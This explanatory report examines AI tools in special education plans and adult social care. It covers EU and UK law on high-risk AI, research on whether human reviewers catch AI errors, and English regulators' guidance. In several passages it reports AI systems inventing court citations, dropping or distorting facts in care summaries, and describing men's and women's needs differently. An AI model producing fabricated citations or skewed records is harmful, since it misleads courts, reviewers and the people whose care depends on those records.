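The AI problem was in the parents' 91-page complaint, which cited three nonexistent court decisions on when the two-year time limit starts to run. It also misstated what a court had decided in a real case. The district pointed out that the citations looked like AI hallucinations (cases invented by a language model). The parents' lawyers didn't address the three nonexistent cases. They called the misstatement a "mere scrivener's error" and explained that they were a very small team who couldn't afford the big legal databases.

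The judge, Cecilia Romero, wrote that citing even one non-existent case undermines the credibility of the whole document. She postponed ruling on the IDEA claim and one other claim, and ordered the lawyers to attend a hearing on 14 April about possible sanctions and how the false citations should affect those claims. She dismissed the constitutional claims for ordinary legal reasons, leaving the parents free to plead them again.

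The invented cases put both the lawyers and the boy's main claim at risk. The district had asked only to exclude events from before October 2022, and the decision to end his IEP came after that date. His lawyers cited the invented cases to try to include earlier events, which his claim could have survived without. But Romero noted that an appeals court had recently treated such citations as sufficient grounds to dismiss an entire appeal.

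The lawyers had also made this kind of error before. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah about another pupil, they had cited two non-existent cases and a non-existent quotation. *Civil Rights Attys Sanctioned After Admitting AI Errors* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge ordered ethics training but imposed no further financial penalty, because the lawyers had "sincerely" accepted responsibility.

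### Parents who use AI to contest a plan

Most parents who disagree with an IEP never reach a court, and AI may help them more than it helped the Wilkes family. An IEP comes with a thick stack of documents in specialist language. Stone reports in *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting* that some parents use AI to understand the terms and prepare for the meeting. One former preschool teacher told him that parents had used it to create a goal for home that matched the one at school. Developers at a Stanford University event in 2024 proposed tools that would simplify IEPs or translate them, which could matter a great deal to a family who can't read the English version.

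Complaints about special education are rising too. Allen (2026), in *Parents are filing more complaints about special education in CT*, found that experts in Connecticut disagree about whether this is because parents know the law better or because AI is helping them write. The two explanations overlap, since a parent can learn the law from a chatbot. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, calls the evidence for AI's role more anecdotal than empirical. In July 2026, a dispute resolution centre funded by the US Department of Education published a guide for parents on using AI in disagreements with schools.

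AI-written complaints from parents are sometimes a nuisance for schools. In *Why School Leaders Should Warn Parents About Using AI For Complaints*, published on Mondaq, a British law firm warns that these complaints are often long and repetitive, which can hide the real problem, and may contain invented law. The firm acts for schools and has won costs from parents who brought baseless claims, so it sees the worst cases, but its advice that a short, clear account works better is sensible. If Leo's mother writes three sentences about the noise in his classroom, the school can act on it the same day.

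A parent also needs some way to match the school's resources. The Wilkes family alleged that no parents had won a due process hearing in Utah for more than 17 years. Romero didn't decide whether this was true, but found that the family hadn't shown why it made the existing legal remedies inadequate. If it is even roughly true, the formal right to a hearing gives parents little protection against a bad plan, and a parent is much better off understanding the draft before she agrees to it than challenging it afterwards.

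### Who checks the tools

Assurance means the checks an organisation uses to show itself and others that a system is fit for its use. In American schools, individual districts and teachers are responsible for much of it. Blad reported in October 2025 that only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to have an AI policy. Thirty-three states had issued guidance, but most of it concerned pupils' use of AI, not teachers'. A requirement like Ohio's is a start because it makes districts write a policy, but a policy about cheating in essays would not help with AI-drafted IEPs.

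Georgia, one of the few states to mention IEPs in its AI guidance, tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as these, partly because parents may feel that an AI-written plan has little to do with their child. The rule is simple, but it would also discourage a tool that only flags blank fields, and teachers who are short of time may keep using AI without telling anyone.

Districts can vet a product before teachers use it. Coleman considers approved tools safer because the district has checked how the company protects pupils' information. Mesquite's review covered state and federal requirements, privacy and security. Morris didn't mention any test of whether the tool treats pupils differently by race or gender, or whether it improved or worsened teachers' goals. A generator that sets every child the same 80% target could still pass a strict privacy review. Districts also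 don't always choose which AI tools reach the classroom, as 24% of teachers told CDT that AI had been added automatically to a product they were already using.

The remaining checks fall to the teacher, and few teachers have learned how to make them. Among all 806 teachers in the CDT survey, 22% had received training that covered risks such as bias and inaccuracy, and 14% had been told what to do when a tool seemed to be producing wrong or biased results. According to Peetz Stephens, the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% in winter 2025. But training in how to write better prompts wouldn't prepare a teacher to notice a difficulty that the AI had invented in a plan.

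Districts can largely choose whether to tell families that they use AI for IEP goals. Vance said there is no agreed standard for when a district should disclose this, and that she would tell families in advance, explain why and let them opt out. In the CDT survey, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before schools use them.

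Coleman and Waterfield have drafted a more detailed framework for IEPs. They recommend that teachers use a list to check each draft for bias, tell the parents, the pupil and the rest of the team that they used AI, mark which parts it generated, and keep a record of their edits. This would take up some of the time the software saves, but it would show the team who wrote each part of the plan, which they can't tell from the finished plan alone. Leo's parents, for example, could see that his teacher herself wrote the goal about asking for a break, and that the software wrote the one about eye contact and nobody changed it.

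## Human oversight: what the law demands and whether it works

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Schools and councils usually provide it by making a teacher or social worker responsible for the AI's draft. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, along with other duties. Under UK data protection law, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person has meaningfully checked the decision. Both approaches depend on the person noticing when the output is wrong, and the evidence on whether people do is mixed.

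### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classifies a system mainly by what its maker intends it for. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include judging someone's eligibility for essential public services, and granting, reducing or withdrawing those services. They also include assessing the level of education a person will receive. Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, lists social services for people in "dependency or old age" among the essential services.

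The Act doesn't govern an English council or an American school, so suppose that Ruth lives in Dublin. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May and apparently not yet finalised, explain how the Commission interprets the list. One example of a high-risk system is software that helps local authorities distribute limited hours of home care among eligible people, which is almost exactly the choice between Ruth and Omar. The same example appears in the Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page for users of the Act. Judging eligibility also includes judging how much someone gets, so a tool that set Ruth's budget would count too.

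An AI system can't avoid being classed as high-risk just because an official takes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that a human check doesn't change what a system is for, so a company can't avoid the label just by telling customers to have someone review the output.

The Act covers only AI systems, though, and another part of its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. A council's points table would probably fall outside the Act even if it decided Ruth's hours, and the flowchart used in Arkansas might have too.

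### What high-risk status requires

Makers can still sell a high-risk system, but they have to manage its risks, document it and examine their data for bias. Article 14 also requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
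- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An Australian delegate who could approve a budget but not amend it would struggle to meet this standard. The Act doesn't specify how much time these people need, although "support" could reasonably include it.

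Article 27 also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national regulator. For Ruth, a good assessment would explain what happens when a woman with dementia can't remember what she told the assessor, rather than just mention "vulnerable users".

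### Whether a summary or a plan would count

Article 6(3) exempts a tool on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The maker judges whether its own product qualifies. A tool never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health or behaviour.

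The European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. A tool that gives an official general information, such as the relevant law, is preparatory. One that produces a recommendation or evaluation of a particular case is not. Here is how some of the tools in earlier sections would probably fare:

| What the tool does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks people waiting for home care | High-risk | The Commission lists it |
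| Turns a conversation into text and a summary | Exempt | The official was present and can check it |
| Drafts a needs assessment, including which outcomes a person can't achieve | High-risk | It evaluates the person's case |
| Recommends a special education placement and a level of support | High-risk | The Commission lists it |
| Drafts goals and accommodations from a teacher's description | Unclear | It may affect how much support the pupil gets |
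| Rewords a plan that the team has already agreed | Exempt, if covered at all | It changes nothing the pupil gets |
| Adapts reading material for a dyslexic pupil | Outside the list | It doesn't grade or place the pupil |

The exemption for summaries is hard to defend. The guidelines do not count sorting information into "useful" and "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, because it involves a value judgement. But a summary sorts everything Ruth said in the same way and then leaves out the less useful part. The official could still read her remark about the bath if software labelled it "less useful", but a summary might omit it.

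The exemption also depends on an official who was present and is *able* to check the summary. Some social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute were able to check a draft but spent two minutes on it. The maker has to classify the product before selling it, so it can't know how carefully users will check. A summary tool with the gender differences that the London test found in Gemma could therefore be exempt from the duties meant to catch them.

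Education plan generators are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, another page of examples, treats software as high-risk if it uses test scores, teachers' comments and medical history to recommend a special education placement, "including the level of support required". A generator that proposed three hours of speech therapy a week for Leo would come close to this, even though his teacher could change the number. It would not come close if it only clarified the wording of goals his team had already agreed. Most of the generators in the American tests fell between these two cases, since they proposed accommodations but left the teacher to decide.

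A company can't avoid the rules by splitting a product in two. If one program summarises Ruth's conversation and passes it to another that proposes her hours, the guidelines treat both as a single high-risk system. Makers of ordinary chatbots don't intend them for deciding placements, but under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the maker's duties. Few schools could meet those duties, and a teacher who pastes Leo's details into a chatbot is unlikely to know they exist.

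Makers that claim an exemption must still document their reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. But the 2026 amendments removed the short summary of those reasons from the database, so Ruth's daughter could find out which exemption a company had claimed, but not why it thought the exemption applied. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning.

### When the EU rules start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

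| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for the uses in Annex III, including public services and education |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates won't move if the standards are late again.

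The last date could matter most to Ruth. A system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design. The European Union applies this exemption to the model as a whole, so copies sold later are exempt too. An Irish authority could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and use it for a year before either the authority or the maker had to comply.

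The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still give oversight of high-risk systems to competent people. Another change should make it easier to test for bias. Organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose if no other data would do and they protect it properly, though the law doesn't require them to run such tests.

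### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

UK data protection law used to ban important decisions made entirely by computer, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as more permissive and built around safeguards.

The law firm Wiggin explains that the special rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

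The change makes less difference in social care than in fields such as lending, because strict limits remain for especially sensitive data, including health data such as records of Ruth's arthritis and dementia. To let a computer decide on her care by itself, a council would generally need either her explicit consent or both a legal basis for such decisions and a substantial public interest. As with recording, her consent might not be freely given.

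Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, is meant to explain how organisations should apply the new definition. An article on recruitment published by the legal directory Chambers describes the test as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

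Suppose software ranks 200 people for assessment and a manager approves the list in ten minutes. That is three seconds a person, which is too short to count as meaningful review. If she instead reads every file and moves 30 people up or down, a human has clearly taken part. Most real reviews are somewhere in between. She might read the top 20 files carefully and skim the rest, so that Ruth, at number 140, gets a less careful review than the woman at number 3.

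Once a person's involvement counts as meaningful, the council no longer owes Ruth any of the special safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. This is reasonable if the first review was good. But it gives a council that wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to provide the least review that will count. A woman whose review barely qualifies may then have less protection than one whose case nobody looked at. Ruth could still complain under social care law and ask the council to correct false information about her.

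A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the test in different ways. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a legally required code of practice on AI.

These rules mostly don't apply to transcription tools, because a social worker makes the decision. If she refuses Ruth help with washing after reading that Ruth "prefers" the sink, the law treats the refusal as a human decision based on a bad record. Under EU law, someone would at least have to assess whether the summary tool was high-risk before anyone used it, even if they concluded that it wasn't.

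In 2024, the US state of Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions. In May 2026, before that law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that is due to start on 1 January 2027.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

To find out whether people notice a computer's mistakes, researchers need cases in which the computer was wrong and the staff didn't know it. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created some of these cases among thousands of ordinary working decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed those decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

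When someone phones the county to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a staff member decides whether to investigate. Since 2016, a program has searched public records about the family and shown staff a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means the child is more likely to have serious further contact with child welfare services, such as removal from home. Staff had to investigate the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approved otherwise.

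The fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and with what staff did.

In an invented example, 100 calls correctly displayed a score of 5, and another 100 displayed a 5 but should have displayed a 15. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often. If staff instead investigated 30 families in the first group and 50 in the second, they must have picked up some of the danger from something other than the score.

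The researchers found that staff changed their decisions after the program was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They corrected only some of the errors, but a fully automatic system would have acted on all of them.

They could do this largely because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker who heard a teacher describe a child's burns had good reason to doubt a score of 5, whether or not she suspected a software fault.

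The study has limits. The wrong scores were not assigned at random, so the families they affected may have differed from the others in other ways. The "right" score was also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from a wrong score and moved closer to the right one did not necessarily protect a child.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. If staff had followed the program alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated would have been 20%. With staff making the decisions, it was 9%. A smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, and the results on accuracy were less clear. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things they thought the program got wrong.

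Staff sometimes correct a program without saying so. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers altered their entries to get the result they wanted. This may help a particular family, but it also hides the fault from anyone who could fix it, because the records make it look as if the worker accepted the program's result.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green reaches a much less hopeful conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting and overriding bad recommendations. The policies therefore make it acceptable for a government to use a flawed algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes.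 When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on that person instead of on whoever bought the system.

The second step fits how councils and the makers of education plan generators leave the checking to social workers and teachers. The first step is harder to reconcile with Allegheny County, where staff did catch some errors, though that falls short of the assurance given in the policies. If a council justifies a tool that is wrong about one person in ten by pointing to its reviewers, it needs to know whether they catch nine in ten of those mistakes or three in ten.

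Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. This would go further than the EU's impact assessment, which requires a public body to describe its oversight but not to provide test results. Small councils that can't run a study for every tool may be able to rely on a supplier that tests reviewers once and publishes the results. However, a test on well-rested volunteers would be weak evidence of how a team with twice its normal caseload would perform.

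### Professionals who review a chatbot's work

Experiments with language models mostly support Green's pessimism. Several involve doctors, who are used to checking other people's conclusions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented patients to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they could use or ignore. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors on three of the patients. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

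All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, far more than most social workers or teachers get, and it covered how to assess AI output critically. Article 14 requires, among other things, awareness of automation bias, but this result suggests that awareness alone doesn't protect people very well. The experiment had no group without AI, though, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other doctors. It doesn't show how many of the doctors given faulty advice would have done better without a chatbot.

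Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this problem in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, although their 1,372 participants weren't professionals. They gave participants reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, people with a correct assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one, and those with a faulty assistant scored 15 points lower. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

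By those figures, an assistant that was right more than about three times in eight would have raised people's average score, because three gains of 25 equal five losses of 15. This is an argument for AI advice, but the people it helped and the people it harmed might not be the same. A tool that is usually right about people with common conditions but usually wrong about people like Harley McAlister, the young man with juvenile Huntington's disease, could raise the average while harming people like him.

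*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that comes closest to checking a drafted assessment. In a simulation, twenty family doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, including four drafts in which the researchers had planted errors. The doctors sent between 35 and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

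Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. The study didn't test a language model, but it bears on the worry about new social workers who learn the job by editing drafts, because wrong suggestions did the most harm to those with the least practice working without them.

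### What a reviewer needs

The staff in Allegheny County and the doctors in these experiments were all conscientious, so the difference is probably due more to their circumstances. A reviewer first needs evidence that didn't come from the machine. The social worker who saw Ruth's empty kitchen can question the draft's sentence about Ruth eating well, but her manager can't. If a manager has to approve the assessment, giving her the recording or a phone call with Ruth would help more than asking her to read the draft twice.

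Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by giving their own answer before they saw the computer's. People also liked those designs least. A social worker could write down her three biggest worries about Ruth before she opens the draft. It would take a couple of minutes, and she would notice if the draft left one out.

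Reviewers also need time, though perhaps less than managers fear. The transcript of a 35-minute conversation takes around 20 minutes to read. Swindon's pilot cut the time for writing up an assessment by two and a half hours. Even if nobody in the pilot read the transcripts, reading every one would still leave a saving of more than two hours. But reviewers will have those 20 minutes only if the council hasn't already counted them as saved and scheduled another visit in that time.

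Authority means being able to change the result in practice as well as on paper. In Allegheny County, staff departed from wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily remove a worker's authority. But *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022), which drew on interviews with workers there and observations of them, found that pressure from the organisation was one of the things that affected how much they relied on the score. A social worker who has to write a page of reasons to increase Ruth's hours, but none to accept the computer's figure, has less authority than her job description suggests.

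Feedback is the condition that care services are least likely to meet. If a social worker leaves the line about the sink in Ruth's record, Ruth may lose her morning visit, and the worker may never hear about it. The worker does hear about drafts that caused trouble for the office. Without feedback on what happens to clients, a reviewer can't learn which kinds of sentence to distrust. Even with feedback, people can be misled. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, faulty advice lowered people's scores although they got immediate feedback and money for correct answers.

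A council can get some feedback on its reviewers by planting errors in practice cases and counting how many they catch. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of the planted ones. Of 1,000 people assessed in a year, 50 would get a faulty draft and, if reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, 20 would be left with a faulty record. If a better tool cuts the error rate to 1%, reviewers may get used to good drafts and start catching only 20% of errors. Eight people would then be left with a faulty record, an improvement due entirely to the tool. Reviewers would correct two faulty drafts a year instead of 30, and the council would need another way to find the remaining eight.

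Planted errors can test only whether reviewers catch mistakes of fact. Choosing whether Ruth or Omar should have the ten hours is a value judgement, so nobody could plant a wrong answer, and no later outcome would show a reviewer that she had chosen wrongly.

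## How adult social care in England checks its AI tools

England has no law specific to AI, and no regulator has to approve a transcription tool or care plan generator before a council or care home starts using it. Checks therefore depend on older laws. The council or care provider that buys the tool, the social worker who uses it, and the inspector share responsibility for these checks with central government, which publishes advice. Islington Council in London tells social workers in its staff manual, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, that there is no statutory guidance on the subject.

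### What a council can check before it buys

Data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Recording Ruth while she talks about her health, her money and her family almost certainly qualifies. The council has to write down what the tool collects, who can see it, where the supplier stores it and what could go wrong for Ruth. If the supplier wants to keep her recording for two years or train its software on it, someone should find out at this stage. The assessment is less likely to reveal that the tool writes "prefers to wash at the sink" about people who can't get into the bath, because someone has to try the tool to discover that.

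An equality impact assessment considers whether a decision could disadvantage people because of their sex, race, disability or another protected characteristic. The Equality Act 2010 requires English councils to consider these effects. It doesn't require a document called an equality impact assessment, but most councils put their analysis in writing. A council buying a summary tool could simply write that it expects no difference between men and women, or it could run a paired test like the one in London.

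In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty because it hadn't done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court didn't accept this as an excuse. A care assessment is very different from facial recognition in a street, but councils have the same equality duty. A council whose supplier won't answer questions about bias would be in a similar position.

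The council has most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask which language model the tool uses, insist on notice before the model changes, and reserve the right to test it. But the council may not know to ask for these things. techUK, the trade body for technology suppliers, told the government in 2026 that councils needed more "commissioning capability", meaning staff who know how to buy such tools well. It was writing about children's services, and its members would benefit from councils buying more, but the point seems right for adult services too.

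techUK also distinguished between standalone AI tools and AI built into the case management systems that councils already use. A council that buys a standalone tool has an obvious moment to carry out its assessments. If a summary button appears one Monday in software the council bought six years ago, there may be no purchase, no pilot and nobody whose job it is to ask questions.

Many care providers can't afford AI applications customised for social care, according to *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, research for the social work regulator. Their staff may instead use a cheap or free general chatbot that the provider may never have assessed.

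Most councils have AI policies, though these can lack detail. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*, a law firm's article, reports on a late-2025 survey of 110 of England's 151 councils. Of these, 79% used AI in children's services but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, which the firm calls "a crisis in waiting". That seems too strong, because only 7% had no AI strategy at all, so most presumably relied on a council-wide one. Such a strategy might be adequate for data security, but it is less likely to cover what a social worker should do when an AI draft misdescribes a child.

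Council staff manuals have a similar weakness. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter added in May, opens with the same list of examples as Islington's because both come from a shared template, which saves small teams a lot of work. Under Islington's version, decisions should always involve "careful consideration and human oversight", but a social worker checking Ruth's draft before her next visit could reasonably ask how much consideration is enough.

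### What the social work regulator expects

Social Work England registers social workers and can restrict their practice or remove them from the register. Its professional standards require social workers to keep clear, accurate records and document how they reach decisions. These standards apply whether a social worker types a record, dictates it or edits a draft, so Ruth is responsible for any false sentence in her assessment, even if software generated it.

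Social Work England, the regulator, has been slower to decide what it expects of social workers who use AI. In 2025 it commissioned a literature review from the Open University and an investigation from the charity Research in Practice, as its publication *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* explains. The research found that few people in the profession were aware of algorithmic bias. This limits how much individual checking can achieve, because social workers who don't know that a model may describe men and women differently have no reason to look for it.

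In May 2026 the regulator held a roundtable with chief and principal social workers, academics and people with experience of receiving care. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) summarises their views, which aren't rules. Participants were clear that AI should not play "any role in making decisions about someone's care", and that regulation should make this explicit. This principle is hard to apply. If a summary leaves out that Ruth takes an hour to wash, and her social worker refuses her a morning visit, the software has played a role in the decision even though it recommended nothing. The principle would rule out most summaries if taken literally, while a looser reading would only rule out letting software make the final decision, which hardly any council is proposing.

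They disagreed about whether the regulator should issue detailed guidance. Some hoped guidance could prevent mistakes that would otherwise end in disciplinary cases. Others thought prescriptive rules might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own use of AI, and would soon be out of date. Some preferred a few lasting principles.

Both worries are reasonable. A social worker who is given a checklist may stop looking for problems that aren't on it. But principles leave her to guess how long to spend on a draft, and the interviews described earlier suggest that social workers' guesses vary widely. The regulator could set a minimum that wouldn't date quickly, such as checking every statement about risk, capacity or a person's limitations against the social worker's own notes or the recording.

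The British Association of Social Workers, the professional body, published its own practice guidance in 2025. In Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, the association's head of policy, Luke Geoghegan, points out that social workers will come across AI even if their employer hasn't introduced it, because they search online. An impact assessment of the official transcription tool doesn't cover those searches. Social Work England also doesn't regulate care workers, so its standards don't apply to the care home staff who review Frank's plan.

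### What inspectors look at

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers, inspects and rates care homes and home care agencies. It states in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that it does not "assess or approve specific technologies", but several of the general regulations it enforces apply to the use of AI. A home must give people the information they need to make choices, protect their dignity and privacy, get proper consent, use safe equipment, and have systems for managing risk. If a home's sensors fail and a resident lies on the floor for six hours, the CQC can act under the rule on safe care without assessing the sensors themselves.

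It has also published principles for providers. AI may support human decisions but not replace them, somebody should monitor its outputs continuously, and people should know what part it plays in their care and have a non-digital alternative if they need one. Providers should deal with known biases, train their staff and carry out a data protection impact assessment. This is progress, since the regulator had no clear guidance in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a report on a project discussed below.

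There is a good argument for inspecting care rather than products. The same lamp can help Frank in a home where someone is free to walk with him at 3 a.m. and confine him in one where nobody is, so his family would learn little from a certificate for the lamp. But this means every home has to evaluate the same product separately. A home with 31 bedrooms can't test whether its care plan software describes women's needs less directly than men's, and no other body does it for them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that counts as a medical device, which may include an app that scores pain but probably not one that summarises a conversation about washing.

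The CQC warns that AI's mistakes can be hard to spot until someone has come to harm, and that human oversight can add to staff workload. It is still working out what AI means for how it registers, assesses and rates services, while also replacing its assessment frameworks. For now, whether a home uses AI does not predict its rating. A daughter who chooses a home rated "good" therefore can't infer that anyone has looked closely at the software that drafts her father's care plan.

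CQC inspects councils separately. Its *Our updated approach to assessing local authorities* describes how inspectors use nine quality statements to judge how well a council carries out its Care Act duties. Inspectors already followed individual cases, and from 2026 they also examine a sample of cases. This could be a check on AI-drafted records, depending on what inspectors compare them with. An inspector who only read Ruth's file would find a clear, well-organised assessment, but might find the error by also asking her about her bath.

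### The September guidance for care providers

The Department of Health and Social Care published its guidance for care providers on 29 September 2026. It covers sensors, chatbots, pain assessment, care planning and office work. For each kind of product, it describes what the product does and some issues to be aware of. The department acknowledges that evidence that generative AI "can create truly personalised care plans is currently limited", and it tells providers that a member of staff must review any such plan for accuracy.

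A care plan can be accurate without being personal, so checking its accuracy is at best an incomplete test. Suppose the software writes that Frank enjoys music, likes to be treated with respect and needs support to stay safe at night. A carer might find all three statements correct, but they would also be true of nearly everyone else in the home. Mentioning his 30 years of night shifts on the railway would help a new carer understand why he gets up at night. A home could check whether its plans are personal by taking the names off five of them and seeing whether a carer who knows the residents can match each plan to the right person.

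The department also lists writing and auditing care plans among the tasks that AI can speed up. A home that bought one product for both might have software checking plans that the same model had written. The software would probably find a missing date, but it could easily judge whether a plan is complete by the same criteria the model used to write it.

Other parts of the guidance are less cautious. The section on sensors describes an AI system as having "the capability to think independently" and alert carers, much as a human would. A bed sensor can usefully alert carers to a change in someone's breathing without thinking independently, and a manager who believed the description might see less need for a night round. The department says that many providers are still only exploring AI, and these providers are the most likely to believe its description.

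### The November guidance for councils

On 20 November 2026 the two departments responsible for social care published joint guidance, the first to cover both children's and adults' services in England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) has a main document and a quick guide for practitioners. It is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care. The departments describe it as a foundation they expect to add to.

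In March, the Department for Education asked councils for evidence in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), saying it knew little about how social workers were using AI in practice. It then paid for a series of meetings between June and October in which councils compared their experience. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes these meetings. By the time the guidance came out, many councils had been using transcription tools for well over a year.

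The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists the uses that ministers encourage: transcribing and summarising case notes, translating information, searching long case histories, and identifying gaps in support. The first three seem clerical, although a summary or a search can leave out something important. Identifying gaps in support requires judgement. Software could detect that Ruth has no night visit, but whether that is a gap depends on how much risk she is willing to take and whether she wants a stranger in the house at night.

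The guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, together with practical advice. It leaves the decision to adopt a tool with each council or provider. It is non-statutory, whereas councils must follow statutory guidance under the Care Act unless they have a good reason to depart from it. Ruth's daughter could cite the November guidance in a complaint, but she would find it harder to argue that a council had acted unlawfully just by ignoring it.

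Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. This is a welcome shift of emphasis, since most councils had left individual social workers responsible for whatever the tools produced. It will have little effect if councils respond by circulating the quick guide rather than setting aside time for checking.

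The evidence that ministers used to promote the guidance is mostly about time. They cite Swindon's 63% cut in administration and say that the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30 (the council's own figure was 35). They say this gives staff more time to care for people, although on their numbers Ruth gets an hour less with her social worker. Their other example is Hey Geraldine, an assistant that Peterborough council built from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered more than 1,200 questions from staff and saved around 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours. The press release doesn't report whether the advice was any good, although an occupational therapist could check this fairly easily by marking a sample of the answers.

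The guidance seems to have drawn little independent comment in its first two weeks, and the published reactions come mainly from ministers and the two chief social workers. In October, before the guidance came out, a charity urged more support for care providers, according to Lepone (2026), in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*. Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in February for broader pilots, a national centre to gather evidence on AI in public services, and a requirement to report publicly on the tools in use. Because the guidance is non-statutory, it can encourage public reporting but can't require it.

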